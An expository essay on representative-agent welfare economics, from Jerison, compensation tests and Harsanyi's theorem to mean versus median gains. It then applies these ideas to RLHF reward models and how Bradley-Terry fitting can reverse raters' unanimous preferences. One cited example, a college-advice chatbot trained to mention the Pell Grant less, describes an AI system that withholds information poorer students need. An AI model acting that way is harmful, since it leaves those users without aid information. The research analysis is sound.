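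Suppose Ann and Ben both prefer A to B, but the agent prefers B to A. Jerison follows one person's indifference curve from A and finds the point where the agent's utility is lowest. He shows that this point cannot be A or the end of the range, so the agent's indifference curve must have the same slope there as that person's. Since the agent's slope is an average of the two people's slopes, the other person's slope must also be the same. Ann and Ben then have identical adjusted demands, which makes the covariance matrix zero. The disagreement therefore cannot arise if the matrix is never zero.

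When Ann and Ben split their income equally, the condition is that they never buy the same basket. In the original household, Ben always buys three times as much fuel as Ann, so the condition holds. In the household whose agent opposes both of them, Ann buys more fuel than Ben when it is cheap and less when it is expensive. With 150 each and fuel at 2, both buy 37.5 units of fuel and 75 of food. The matrix is zero there, so the proposition does not apply. Jerison notes that the result does not generalise to more than two people and two goods.

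### A Pareto consistent agent without an optimal division

Jerison's Example D has a Pareto consistent agent even though it fails Samuelson's condition that someone always divides income optimally. Ann and Ben again have equal incomes, y each. Food costs 1 and fuel costs p, and their indirect utilities are

**Ann: y² / p**

**Ben: y² / p − p.**

The example applies when y is at least p, since Ben's formula would otherwise have him buy a negative amount of food. Adding up their purchases and looking for a utility function that would produce them gives an agent with total income Y = 2y and indirect utility

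**Y² / p − 2p.**

(Jerison prints the last term without the 2, which does not affect his conclusion.) The agent's utility is twice the sum of Ann's and Ben's utilities. It therefore rises whenever both are better off, so the agent is Pareto consistent.

But the equal split minimises that sum. With fuel at 1 and an income of 2 each, Ann's utility is 4 and Ben's is 3. Moving 0.1 of income from Ann to Ben changes their utilities to 3.61 and 3.41, so the sum rises from 7 to 7.02. Moving 0.1 from Ben to Ann raises the sum by the same amount.

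No other smooth social welfare function would make the equal split optimal either. An extra penny adds the same amount to Ann's utility as to Ben's, so a planner who found an equal split optimal would have to value small gains to each of them equally. This is true of every pair of utilities they can reach under the rule, so in that range the planner would have to care only about the sum of their utilities, and such a planner would not choose an equal split. Jerison reaches the same conclusion from the covariance matrix, which would have to be positive semidefinite if the rule were optimal. It is not, because Ben buys more fuel than Ann but would spend less of any extra money on it.

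A defender can therefore trust an agent to respect unanimous preferences without claiming that the government divides income well. But the welfare measure may be unattractive. In this household, the agent's utility is a sum that would rise if Ann and Ben became less equal, and the agent's ranking does not reveal this. Jerison still regarded describing all the communities whose agents are Pareto consistent as an open problem.

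### Whether real groups have a representative agent

Later work has found more groups that do. Dubé, Joo and Kim, in *Discrete-Choice Models and Representative Consumer Theory*, study shoppers who treat competing products as perfect substitutes but value them differently. These shoppers always have a representative agent, and it is suitable for judging welfare. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev use Eisenberg's condition to explain why the agent exists, since these shoppers have homothetic preferences. They also show that, although each shopper buys only one product, a group of them can produce the total demand that trade models commonly assume, in which an agent buys some of every product.

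These agents can still misstate the total of everyone's gains and losses. The agent's figure is the lowest possible total when gains and losses are measured at the old prices, but Sandomirskiy and Ushchev show that it is the highest when they are measured at the new prices. In their tariff example, the agent's loss at the new prices is 3, while the actual losses could exceed the gains by 30. The range of possible totals is much narrower for small price changes, at most about total income times half the square of the largest percentage change. If no price changes by more than 10%, this is about 0.5% of total income.

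Other evidence is less favourable. *Aggregation without the aggravation?* (Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues, 2012) tested Gorman's condition on a panel of Spanish households. The test used each household's purchases directly and did not assume a particular form for its preferences, which gave the representative agent a better chance than most earlier tests. The condition still failed, even within small groups of households similar in age and schooling. Sorting the households by similar preferences required many types, and the paper recommended macroeconomic models with a continuum of different people over models with a few representative agents.

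Gorman's condition requires an agent that works for every division of income, so an economy that fails it may still have an agent for one fixed distribution rule. *Revealed Preference and Aggregation* (2015), by the same researchers, derives a test of Samuelson's condition. The data pass if some set of numbers for households' utilities and social weights fits them, but an economist who fails to find such a set can never be sure that none exists. The researchers can make the test conclusive only by adding an assumption about the social weights or about how much extra money is worth to each household.

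Jackson and Yariv's stricter standard requires an agent to have the same type of preferences as the people it represents, and they prove that this is possible only in very special cases. For private consumption, utility must be linear in consumption, and differences between people can only add a constant to it. Almost no macroeconomic model meets this requirement. For example, the two people who give each year 0.93 and 0.97 times the weight of the year before have a Pareto consistent agent if their wealth is equal, by Eisenberg's result. But this agent gives the second year about 0.94 times the weight of the first, and after thirty years it gives each year about 0.95 times the weight of the year before. A model that uses one constant figure for its agent, as Lucas's does, therefore cannot represent them exactly.

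Gorman joked in 1976 that a representative agent could be "radiantly happy when those he represents are miserable". Jerison's results show that this is very unlikely on a large scale in standard macroeconomic models. The worst case Jerison found lowers the answer in Lucas's calculation from 42% to about 40%, whereas reducing the yearly weight from 0.95 to 0.93 lowers it to 32%. Economists who doubt such a model have more reason to question its assumptions about how patient people are and whether they all have the same preferences. On this point, Jerison's defence of the representative agent is stronger than Kirman's case for abandoning it.

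Kirman has a stronger case when he doubts that real groups behave like one person. Jerison agrees that his own bounds do not "extend the applicability of representative consumer models very far", because many communities have no representative agent. The lemma still limits how much compensation people need in those communities, but using an agent that predicts their purchases badly can lead to wrong conclusions about welfare for that reason alone.

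An economist who has the individual data needed to certify an agent before using it may not need the agent. In the 2025 version of their paper, Chambers and Echenique test directly whether a proposed division of goods could be efficient, meaning that no other division of the same goods would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. They use each person's past choices to rank baskets, much as in the test described earlier, and check whether some other division would be an improvement by those comparisons alone. They use similar comparisons to test whether the winners from a policy could compensate the losers. Both tests are often inconclusive when people have made few informative choices, but neither requires the group to behave like one person.

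## Whether everyone gains when the representative agent gains

A Pareto consistent agent gains whenever everyone in the group gains. Economists who judge policies by an agent's utility usually want to infer the converse, that a reform that makes the agent better off also makes people better off. Pareto consistency does not justify that inference.

In the constructed example where Ann and Ben have incomes of 12 and 16, their representative agent spends five-sevenths of its money on food and is Pareto consistent by Eisenberg's result. Food and fuel both start at a price of 1. The price of food then falls to 0.5 and the price of fuel rises to 5, while incomes stay the same.

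| | Ann | Ben | Representative agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys before | 8 food, 4 fuel | 12 food, 4 fuel | 20 food, 8 fuel |
| Buys after | 16 food, 0.8 fuel | 24 food, 0.8 fuel | 40 food, 1.6 fuel |
| Utility before | 6.35 | 9.12 | 15.39 |
| Utility after | 5.89 | 10.25 | 15.95 |
| Change in log utility | −0.074 | +0.118 | +0.035 |

These utilities double when a person can buy twice as much of everything, so a change of 0.01 in log utility is equivalent to about a 1% change in income. Ann loses because she spends a third of her income on fuel, while Ben spends only a quarter of his. The agent spends two-sevenths, which is low enough for it to gain.

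At the new prices, Ann needs another 0.93 to be as well off as before. Ben could give up to 1.77 without being worse off than before, so he could compensate Ann and still gain. But the distribution rule doesn't make him pay her, since it gives Ann 12 and Ben 16 in both situations. The agent's utility would be the same whether or not he paid, because it depends only on prices and total income.

A gain for a Pareto consistent representative agent guarantees only that at least one person gains. If nobody gained, a tiny rise in total income in the old situation would make everyone strictly prefer it to the new one, while the agent would still prefer the new one, contradicting Pareto consistency.

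The representative agent can gain even when only one person in a large group does. Suppose a landlord receives 90 of a village's total income of 100 and spends it all on wine, while the other villagers share the remaining 10 and spend it all on bread. If wine becomes 10% cheaper and bread doubles in price, the landlord can buy 11% more wine, and everyone else can buy only half as much bread. The village's representative agent, which spends 90% of its income on wine, is 2.6% better off.

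In some groups, everyone gains whenever the agent gains. People with identical homothetic preferences and fixed income shares always gain or lose by the same percentage. The planner described earlier makes Ann and Ben gain or lose together, even with different preferences, by dividing income so that their utilities are always equal.

### Which welfare function the agent maximises

By the theorem of Dow and Werlang mentioned earlier, an agent is Pareto consistent exactly when its preferences come from some social welfare function w. The agent then ranks every situation A by

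**w(v_1(A), …, v_m(A)).**

An agent that ranks situations by such a function is Pareto consistent. To prove the converse, suppose an agent is Pareto consistent and two situations give each person the same utility. The agent must be indifferent between them. Otherwise, a small rise in total income in the lower-ranked situation would make everyone prefer it, while the agent would still rank it lower.

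The agent's ranking of a situation therefore depends only on people's utilities in it. For each list of utilities the group can reach, we can define w as the agent's utility in any situation that produces that list. Because the agent is Pareto consistent, w rises when everyone's utility does.

For Ann and Ben, w is Eisenberg's product, with Ann's utility raised to the power 3/7 and Ben's to the power 4/7. The theorem guarantees that a function like this exists, but gives no reason to think anyone would endorse it.

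For example, a planner who adds up Ann's and Ben's log utilities, giving Ann's twice the weight, would oppose the price change. So would anyone who gave Ann's log utility more than about 1.58 times the weight of Ben's. The planner's and the representative agent's rankings both respect unanimity, but they weigh Ann's loss against Ben's gain differently. Most reforms have losers, so an economist usually has to decide how to weigh losses against gains before recommending one.

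### Why richer people count for more

Jerison's 1990 book chapter examined how the representative agent weighs gains against losses. According to Jerison's later summary, the agent's preferences are locally like a compensation test and give more weight to richer people.

The agent's preference resembles a compensation test because, for a small change, the agent's money gain is the sum of everyone's. The agent prefers the change exactly when this sum is positive, which means the winners gain enough money to pay the losers in full.

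A sum of money gains counts a pound equally whoever receives it, but a pound does not raise everyone's utility equally. In log utility, an extra 1 is worth about 1/12 to Ann and 1/16 to Ben. To convert a small change in log utility into money, we therefore multiply it by the person's income, which gives Ben's changes a third more weight than Ann's. With these preferences, the same weights give the agent's gain even for large price changes:

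**(12 × −0.0744 + 16 × 0.1175) / 28 = 0.035.**

If Ann had 18 of the 28 and Ben had 10, the same price change would affect each of them by the same percentage as before, but the agent would lose 0.6% instead of gaining, because Ann would now be the richer of the two.

For large changes, the agent's gain does not even guarantee that the winners could compensate the losers. In the village, the agent gains although the landlord could give up only 9 at the new prices without being worse off than before, and the villagers would need another 10 to be as well off as before. In his 1994 article, Jerison related the agent's preferences to a version of the compensation test and worked out when economists can use both without contradiction.

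### The dispute over compensation that nobody pays

Economists have long disputed whether it matters that Ben never pays Ann. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed the compensation test in 1939, when many economists had given up trying to compare one person's utility with another's. According to *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners. Kaldor thought an economist needed to show only that the winners could fully compensate the landowners and still be better off, and that whether they should actually do so was "a political question".

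This is a reasonable division of labour. If a reform passes the test, combining it with suitable payments would leave everyone better off, and rejecting it wastes that opportunity. An economist can point this out without any special authority to say what landowners deserve. Hicks wanted reformers to state which taxes or other policies could compensate the losers, though he did not think governments should always compensate them. In 1941 he added that if a society keeps adopting reforms that pass the test, nearly everyone will probably be better off in the long run, because the losers from one reform will gain from others.

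The obvious objection is that Ann gets only the new prices, without the 0.93 from Ben, and they leave her worse off. Later reforms may not make up for her loss, because the same people may lose each time. If the landlord gains 2 and the villagers lose 1, a tenth of everything they have, a reform passes the test, however many similar reforms came before it. Hicks recognised that the taxes needed to actually compensate the losers might reduce production, and that economists should count this loss.

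In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that the test can also be inconsistent, because a reform and its reversal can both pass. Suppose Ann mainly wants food and Ben mainly wants fuel. Before a reform, the household has plenty of food but Ben owns nearly everything. After it, the household has plenty of fuel but Ann owns nearly everything. The reform passes because the new supply of fuel is large enough to make Ben better off than he was before and still leave Ann more than the little she had. Reversing the reform also passes, because the old supply of food could make both of them better off than they are after it.

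Scitovsky proposed approving a reform only if reversing it would fail the compensation test. Paul Samuelson replied in 1950 that the result still depends on how people happen to divide the goods before and after the reform. He would approve a reform only if, for every way of dividing the old goods, some way of dividing the new ones made everyone better off. This avoids contradictions, but it can't rank the two situations if a reform produces more fuel and less food and some divisions of the old goods are better than any division of the new ones.

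Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that adding up the money winners could pay and losers would need can also give the wrong answer. In a made-up example, Ann and Ben again have incomes of 12 and 16. When food and fuel each cost 1, they buy 20 units of food and 8 of fuel between them. If Ann's income is instead 3, Ben's is 28 and food costs 1.15, with fuel still at 1, they buy the same totals, but Ben gets most of both.

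| | Ann | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From incomes of 12 and 16 to incomes of 3 and 28 | −10.17 | +10.23 | +0.06 |
| Back again | +9.27 | −9.21 | +0.05 |

The sum is positive in both directions, although the household has the same goods throughout. Ben could not pay Ann 10.17 and have money left over, because under either division, neither of them can be made better off without hurting the other. The sum is calculated as if prices stayed the same while he paid her, but the price of food would fall as money moved back to Ann.

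The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law lists cases in which adding up the gains is safe. One is when relative prices do not change, which cost-benefit studies normally assume. Another is when people have identical homothetic preferences.

A representative agent has an advantage over compensation tests because it maximises a single utility function, so it cannot prefer a reform to the status quo and also prefer the status quo to the reform. But this consistency doesn't make the agent's weights fair or compensate Ann.

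### Harsanyi's theorem

A planner can start with individuals' utilities and choose openly how to combine them, instead of looking for a representative agent in the group's total purchases. John Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem (1955) is the best-known argument for taking a weighted sum.

The theorem is about lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability, such as a 50% chance that the price of fuel will double. It relies on conditions for ranking lotteries that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had set out. A person must be able to rank all lotteries, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C. Very small changes in probability must not reverse a preference. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, at the same odds, must leave their order unchanged. A person who meets these conditions has a utility function U and always prefers the lottery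 with the higher expected utility, which is the average of U over the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the theorem with three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences meet these conditions.
- The preferences of a social observer, who judges what is best for the group, meet them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. If at least one person prefers the first lottery and nobody prefers the second, the observer prefers the first.

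The observer must then rank every lottery p by

**W(p) = a_1 U_1(p) + … + a_m U_m(p) + b,**

where the weights a_i are positive.

The proof starts like Dow and Werlang's. If two lotteries give each person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so the observer must be too. W therefore depends only on people's expected utilities, so we can write it as f(U_1, …, U_m).

If a fair coin decides between lotteries p and q, each person's expected utility is halfway between their utilities from p and q. The observer also maximises expected utility, so W for the coin toss is halfway between W(p) and W(q). The value of f at the midpoint between two lists of utilities is therefore the average of its values at the two lists, and the same holds for any other odds. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, uses the fact that functions with this property are linear, apart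 from a constant. So f must be a weighted sum of the utilities plus b.

If some change helps Ann and leaves everyone else indifferent, the observer must prefer it, so Ann's weight is positive. There may be no such change, for example if Ann and another person always want the same things. The weights are then not unique, but we can still choose positive ones.

Dow and Werlang's w can be curved, so a planner who uses it can care more about Ann's losses when she is already badly off. Harsanyi's observer cannot do this, because the coin-toss argument forces f to be straight. If the observer would accept a loss of 2 units of Ann's utility for a gain of 1 unit of Ben's, they must accept that trade however badly off Ann is. (They can still favour giving money to the poor, since an extra pound may raise a poor person's utility more.)

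Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's approach ignores fairness. Suppose Ann and Ben both need a medicine, but there is only one dose. The observer gives their utilities equal weight and thinks each would benefit equally from it. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that tossing a coin for the dose is no better than giving it to Ann. Anyone who thinks Ben deserves a chance has to reject one of the theorem's assumptions, probably the one that the observer should rank lotteries as a single person would.

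### The weights and the comparison of people

Harsanyi's theorem shows that weights exist, but does not determine what they should be. If we multiply Ann's utility function by 10, it still represents the same preferences, and if we also divide her weight by 10, the observer's ranking does not change. So saying that Ann's weight is three times Ben's means nothing until someone explains how to compare a unit of her utility with a unit of his.

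Amartya Sen complained that the weights could also change with the utilities, whereas utilitarians want to fix them in advance. Mongin answered by proving a version of the theorem that covers every possible set of utilities. It adds the assumption that the observer's ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities from those two options. The same weights then apply whatever people turn out to want. To make the weights equal, one still has to assume that the ranking wouldn't change if people swapped utilities with each other.

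Sen's deeper objection is that these utilities may not measure how well off people are. Suppose Ann would rather have 500 for certain than a coin toss between 1,000 and nothing. Her utility function must then rise more from the first 500 than from the second. The second 500 might do less for her, or she might just dislike gambling. The theorem uses the same numbers in either case. Mongin and Pivato accept that the axioms alone do not make the numbers a measure of welfare. They reply that this doesn't prove the numbers are a bad measure, and that further assumptions could link them to welfare, although each would need its own defence.

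Harsanyi had another argument, which gives everyone the same weight. In it, an observer has an equal chance of being each person in society, with that person's preferences as well as their income. An observer who maximises expected utility will rank policies by the average of everyone's utilities. But the observer has to judge whether living Ann's life with Ann's tastes is better than living Ben's life with Ben's, and it isn't obvious that anyone can. The formula also doesn't fix the scale of each person's utility, so equal weights mean little without a way to compare those scales.

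The theorem is also limited when people disagree about probabilities. Suppose a project gives Ann 3 units of utility and costs Ben 4 if next year is wet, but costs Ann 4 and gives Ben 3 if it is dry. Ann is 90% sure that it will be wet, and Ben is 90% sure that it will be dry. Each expects to gain 2.3, so both want the project. An observer who gives them equal weight knows that their total utility will fall by 1 whatever the weather. The observer therefore cannot both maximise expected utility and respect their unanimous preference. Mongin and Pivato report a general theorem that if two people differ in both their utilities and their probabilities, and agree about at least one choice, no observer can meet Harsanyi's assumptions as extended to personal probabilities.

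These are serious gaps, but they do not make Harsanyi's approach worse than using a representative agent, whose preferences also imply weights. In Ann and Ben's household, adding their log utilities, weighted by their incomes, gives the same ranking as the agent's preferences. A planner who uses Harsanyi's formula has to state the weights, so others can dispute them.

Economists often avoid the problem by assuming that people all have the same preferences and care only about themselves. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, observes that they have often simplified utilitarian policy analysis this way.

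### Why the weighted sum is rarely another person of the same kind

An economist who has chosen the weights may still want to describe the result as one typical person, with a single figure for patience or caution. Jackson and Yariv require a representative agent to have the same type of preferences as the people it represents, and they show that weighted sums usually don't meet this requirement.

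Their example involves attitudes to risk. Suppose Ann and Ben both benefit from the same reward x, such as spending on a local park, and each has the utility function

**(x^(1−a) − 1) / (1 − a).**

The number a measures how much a person dislikes risks that are proportional to x, and for each person it is the same at every x. If the weights are λ_1 and λ_2, the corresponding figure for the weighted sum of their utilities is

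**(λ_1 a_1 x^(−a_1) + λ_2 a_2 x^(−a_2)) / (λ_1 x^(−a_1) + λ_2 x^(−a_2)).**

This is an average of a_1 and a_2, but it changes with x, so no single value of a describes a planner who maximises the sum. For instance, if Ann's figure is 0.2, Ben's is 0.8 and their weights are equal, the planner's figure is 0.76 when x is 0.01, 0.50 when x is 1 and 0.24 when x is 100. The planner is almost as cautious as Ben when the reward is small and almost as bold as Ann when it is large.

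For shared goods, the average of people's utilities has the same form as each person's utility only if the feature that differs between people appears in a separate term. For example, Ann's utility might be the benefit of a park minus its cost, and Ben's the benefit minus three times the cost. The average is then the benefit minus twice the cost, which has the same form.

For private goods, Jackson and Yariv ask whether the weighted sum of people's utilities can equal a representative agent's utility from the weighted average of their consumption. Suppose we take a little from Ben and give Ann just enough to keep that average unchanged. The representative agent's utility stays the same, so the weighted sum must too. This has to hold however much Ann and Ben already consume, so an extra unit must always add the same amount to a person's utility. Jackson and Yariv's standard therefore requires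 utility to be linear in consumption.

This is a good reason not to treat a society as one person with average patience and average caution. But a planner can still maximise a weighted sum of utilities, which rises when everyone's utility rises, without describing it as anybody's preferences.

### What an average gain can hide

Applied economists often summarise a price change by what it is worth to people in money. A person's compensating variation is the amount of money they could give up after the change and still be as well off as before. It is negative if they would need extra money to be as well off. In the example at the start of this section, it is 1.77 for Ben and −0.93 for Ann, so the average is 0.42.

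Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, explain that the average is the amount per person that a government could collect without making anyone worse off than before, if it could charge or pay each person according to their own preferences. No government knows enough to do this. The average can rank policies in a cycle, for the same reason that compensation tests can contradict themselves. They also cite work by Matthew Backus and colleagues showing that the average implicitly gives more weight to people with high incomes.

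Averaging people's utilities instead of their money gains avoids circular rankings. But how to scale one person's utility against another's cannot be inferred from choices alone, so the economist has to decide that first.

Either average can show a gain even when most people lose. If nine people each lose 1 and a tenth gains 20, the average gain is 1.1, while the median person loses 1. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey expect gains and losses to be lopsided particularly when wealthy people's purchases respond little to prices. They suggest reporting the median compensating variation alongside the mean, and point out that the median does not require comparing utilities between people.

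However, the median conflicts with Harsanyi's assumptions. Suppose there are three people and three policies. Each policy gives a different person 10 and takes 1 from each of the other two, so the median person always loses 1. If the government picks a policy at random, each person has a one-in-three chance of getting 10 and an expected gain of about 2.7. If they judge lotteries by expected gains, all three prefer the random choice to doing nothing, but a planner who looks at the median under each policy rejects it.

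Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey therefore justify the median by combining people's choices rather than their utilities. Each person's choices are partly random, and the probability that society chooses a policy is a weighted average of the probabilities that individuals would choose it. They prove that a Pareto condition adapted to choices leads to this rule. The rule supports using the median or other points in the distribution of gains, such as the gain of the person a tenth of the way up from the biggest loser.

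The median can mislead too. If six people gain 1 and four lose 50, the median person is better off, but the mean is a loss of 19.4, so reporting both the mean and the median would expose the problem. In the landlord's village, if there are at least two villagers and they share the bread equally, the mean and the median compensating variation would both show a loss, although the representative agent gains.

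## One objective fitted to many people's choices in AI training

AI developers also fit one function to many people's choices and then use it to rank outcomes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they ask human raters to compare pairs of responses that a chatbot has written to the same prompt. They fit a reward model, a function that scores each response, to these comparisons. They then train the chatbot to write responses with high scores.

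AI developers can ask raters directly whether they prefer response A to response B, and the raters' choices don't depend on prices or incomes. Economists can rarely ask everyone in a country to choose between two tax systems, so they have to infer people's preferences from their purchases. Jerison's representative agent matches the group's purchases in every situation, yet it can prefer one option when everyone in the group prefers the other. This could not happen with a reward model that matched the raters' choices between every pair of responses, because if every rater chose A over B, the model would have to score A higher.

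Real reward models don't match every choice that raters make. Raters compare only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, and when they disagree, a single set of scores usually cannot reproduce all their choices. A reward model can therefore score B above A even though every rater prefers A.

### How comparisons become scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula. If A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is

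**P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).**

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, and a response that scores 2.2 higher wins 90% of the time. For each comparison, developers calculate a penalty of ln(1 + exp(loser's score − winner's score)), and choose the scores that minimise the total penalty. These scores make the raters' actual choices most probable.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that fitting one objective to many people's choices treats conflicting choices as noisy observations of one underlying truth. This is reasonable if raters are checking a sum and sometimes make mistakes. If they want different things, fitting the scores also determines whose wishes count for more.

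Developers then train the chatbot to raise its average score, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the trained chatbot's probability of giving a response is proportional to

**original probability × exp(β × score),**

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If β is 1, a score advantage of 2.2 makes a response nine times as likely relative to its rival as it was before. If β is 2, it becomes 81 times as likely, so training can turn a modest error in the scores into a large change in behaviour.

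### Four responses and three comparisons

In this constructed example, raters have the following rankings of four responses to one prompt.

| Share of raters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 40% | A, B, D, C |
| 50% | D, C, A, B |
| 10% | A, C, B, D |

Suppose every rater prefers A to B, but developers only ask them to compare A with C, B with D, and C with D. Raters split 50–50 on the first two comparisons, and 90% choose D over C. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these results gives A and C the same score, B and D the same score, and D a score ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than C's. B therefore scores about 2.2 higher than A, so the reward model predicts that 90% of raters would choose B over A, although none would.

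The predictions for the three observed comparisons are exactly right, so checking them would not reveal the problem. Four scores have three differences that developers can adjust freely, so they could have fitted any three percentages between 0 and 100 for these comparisons. As with Kirman's agent fitted to two situations, the ranking of the two options comes from an assumption about the form of the function.

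The formula assumes that a response has the same strength in every comparison. B does as well against D as A does against C, and D is much stronger than C, so the formula rates B much stronger than A. But the formula cannot record who made each choice, so its ratings don't reflect that the same half of the raters chose A over C and B over D, while the other half chose C and D.

Developers can correct this by asking raters to choose between A and B, but a few comparisons are not enough. The table shows what happens if every rater they ask chooses A.

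| Frequency of A–B comparisons, relative to each of the other three pairs | Response with the higher score | Difference in scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | B | 2.2 |
| 10% | B | 1.0 |
| 20% | B | 0.3 |
| 28% | neither | 0 |
| 100% | A | 1.2 |

To find the turning point, we can use the fact that, when the total penalty is smallest, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If w is the relative frequency of A–B comparisons, A and B have equal scores when

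**[(1 + w) / (1 − w)]² × (0.1 + 0.5w) / (0.9 − 0.5w) = 1,**

which gives w ≈ 0.28. At any lower frequency, the other comparisons outweigh a unanimous answer to the very question that matters.

### Comparing every pair equally often

The reversal cannot happen if raters compare every pair equally often and each response can have any score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, under these conditions and with unlimited data, the fitted scores put responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others.

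The proof uses the same fact, that a response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. When every response faces the same opponents equally often, a response with a higher score has more predicted wins. The response with more actual wins must therefore have the higher score.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | – | 100% | 50% | 50% | 67% |
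| B wins | 0% | – | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| C wins | 50% | 60% | – | 10% | 40% |
| D wins | 50% | 50% | 90% | – | 63% |

The fitted order is now A, D, C, B, so B falls from joint first to last. The Borda count ranks A above B when everyone prefers A to B, because anyone who prefers B to a third response also prefers A to it. A therefore wins at least as often as B against every other response, and also wins every comparison with B.

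But the Borda order can change even if no rater's opinion of the responses does. Suppose developers add a lightly reworded copy of C that raters like exactly as much as C. D does well against C, so adding the copy raises D's average to 70%, while A's falls to 62.5%, and D overtakes A. Halpern and colleagues point out that this is a particular risk with language models, which tend to produce many versions of the same answer. They describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-copies, but developers must then decide how to measure similarity.

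Raters can also gain by lying. If the half who like D best claimed to prefer B to A, A's average would fall to 50% and D would get the highest score. Siththaranjan and colleagues show more generally that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

They also give an example in which the scores don't reflect how much a choice matters to people. A chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its raters come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly improves the answers for most students but deprives poorer ones of information they may need to afford college. This can happen even if one answer always scores higher than another when everyone prefers it.

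### Rewards that depend on features

A reward model has to score responses that no rater has seen, so developers cannot choose a separate score for every possible response. Instead, the model calculates each score from features of the text. The simplest version uses a linear function, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a linear reward fitted to raters' rankings can reverse a preference they all share, even if every rater ranks every response and all pairs count equally. This can happen even when each rater's own ranking comes from a linear reward, so the model could represent any one rater's preferences.

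Their theorem applies to any penalty function ℓ that takes a value below ℓ(0) somewhere and is either strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing. This includes the Bradley-Terry penalty. For each such function, the scores with the lowest total penalty reverse a unanimous preference for some set of responses and raters. The theorem also shows that these methods can reject a ranking that a majority supports on every pair, even when linear rewards could produce it.

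The proof starts with three responses with two features each: a at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0). A majority ranks them a, b, c from best to worst, and everyone else ranks them c, b, a. If the majority is two-thirds, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry weights are about 0.47 on the first feature and 0 on the second.

Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each response. The copy of c, called c′, has slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second, for instance (−0.001, 0.0005). Both groups prefer c′ to c, the majority because it cares a lot about the second feature and the minority because it dislikes the first. But the fitted weights stay close to 0.47 and 0, so c gets the higher score. The weights barely change because the two responses are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the total penalty.

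Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the proof contains an incorrect set of weights, which is easy to correct. The majority's printed weights are (1, 1), which would make the majority prefer c. With c′ where we have put it, weights of (1, 4) give the ranking the proof needs.

Misranking two nearly identical responses in the training data can lead to a large mistake when the chatbot writes something new, because with linear rewards the ranking of two responses depends only on the direction in which their features differ. The fitted weights would also put c above a response at (−100, 50), by about 47 points if the second weight is close to zero, although every rater would strongly prefer that response. Jerison's lemma gives no comparable limit here, because it relies on what a group can afford.

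### Better models or better data

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that a more flexible reward model does not guarantee a solution to the problem. They let rewards include powers and products of the features up to a fixed limit on the total power, and construct a counterexample for every such limit. The counterexample needs 8 responses for a limit of 2 and 112 for a limit of 10. They prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. They expect it to hold for larger networks, but have not proved this.

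This is consistent with the Borda result. A sufficiently flexible model could assign any combination of scores to a fixed list of responses, but if the list is long enough, the same model can't produce every combination. Reward models have many parameters, but there are far more possible responses.

Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the weights. When raters disagree about a pair of responses, a large difference between the two scores incurs a large penalty because it contradicts some of the raters. Disagreement therefore keeps the weights small, and the fitting procedure chooses them to reduce the total penalty as much as possible. Frequent comparisons and comparisons between very different responses have the most influence on that choice, so the fitted scores can easily contradict a unanimous preference between two similar responses.

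They also find a setting in which linear rewards never reverse a unanimous preference. The differences between the compared responses must all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, and at least two raters must have different preferences. Each rater's penalty then depends only on the size of the fitted weights and how closely they align with that rater's own. If the fitted weights reversed a unanimous preference, developers could turn them towards that preference without changing their size. This would align them more closely with every rater's weights and lower the total penalty, so the original weights could not have been the best.

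Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling the differences. Making the directions uniform is much harder, because the directions depend on which responses the chatbot writes. Even in this ideal setting, the fitted rewards can go against a consistent majority.

### How often the reversals happen

A defender of current methods can reply that large groups are almost never unanimous. If 95% of people prefer A to B, five randomly chosen raters will all choose A about 77% of the time, but a hundred will do so about 0.6% of the time. Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that such agreement becomes less likely as the number of raters grows. Halpern and colleagues also doubt that perfect unanimity is common, but think the failure is still worth studying because it means ignoring "the strongest possible consensus signal".

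Unanimity is more realistic when the "raters" are a few written principles. In some training methods, people or AI systems compare responses separately on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and developers combine the results. A response that is better on all three should score higher. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that their results matter most in this case.

Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often reversals occur in data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements to help groups find common ground. In each of the 2,710 cases, five people ranked four statements. The researchers drew random samples of 500 cases, described each statement with 768 numerical features and fitted linear Bradley-Terry rewards. On average, these rewards reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences.

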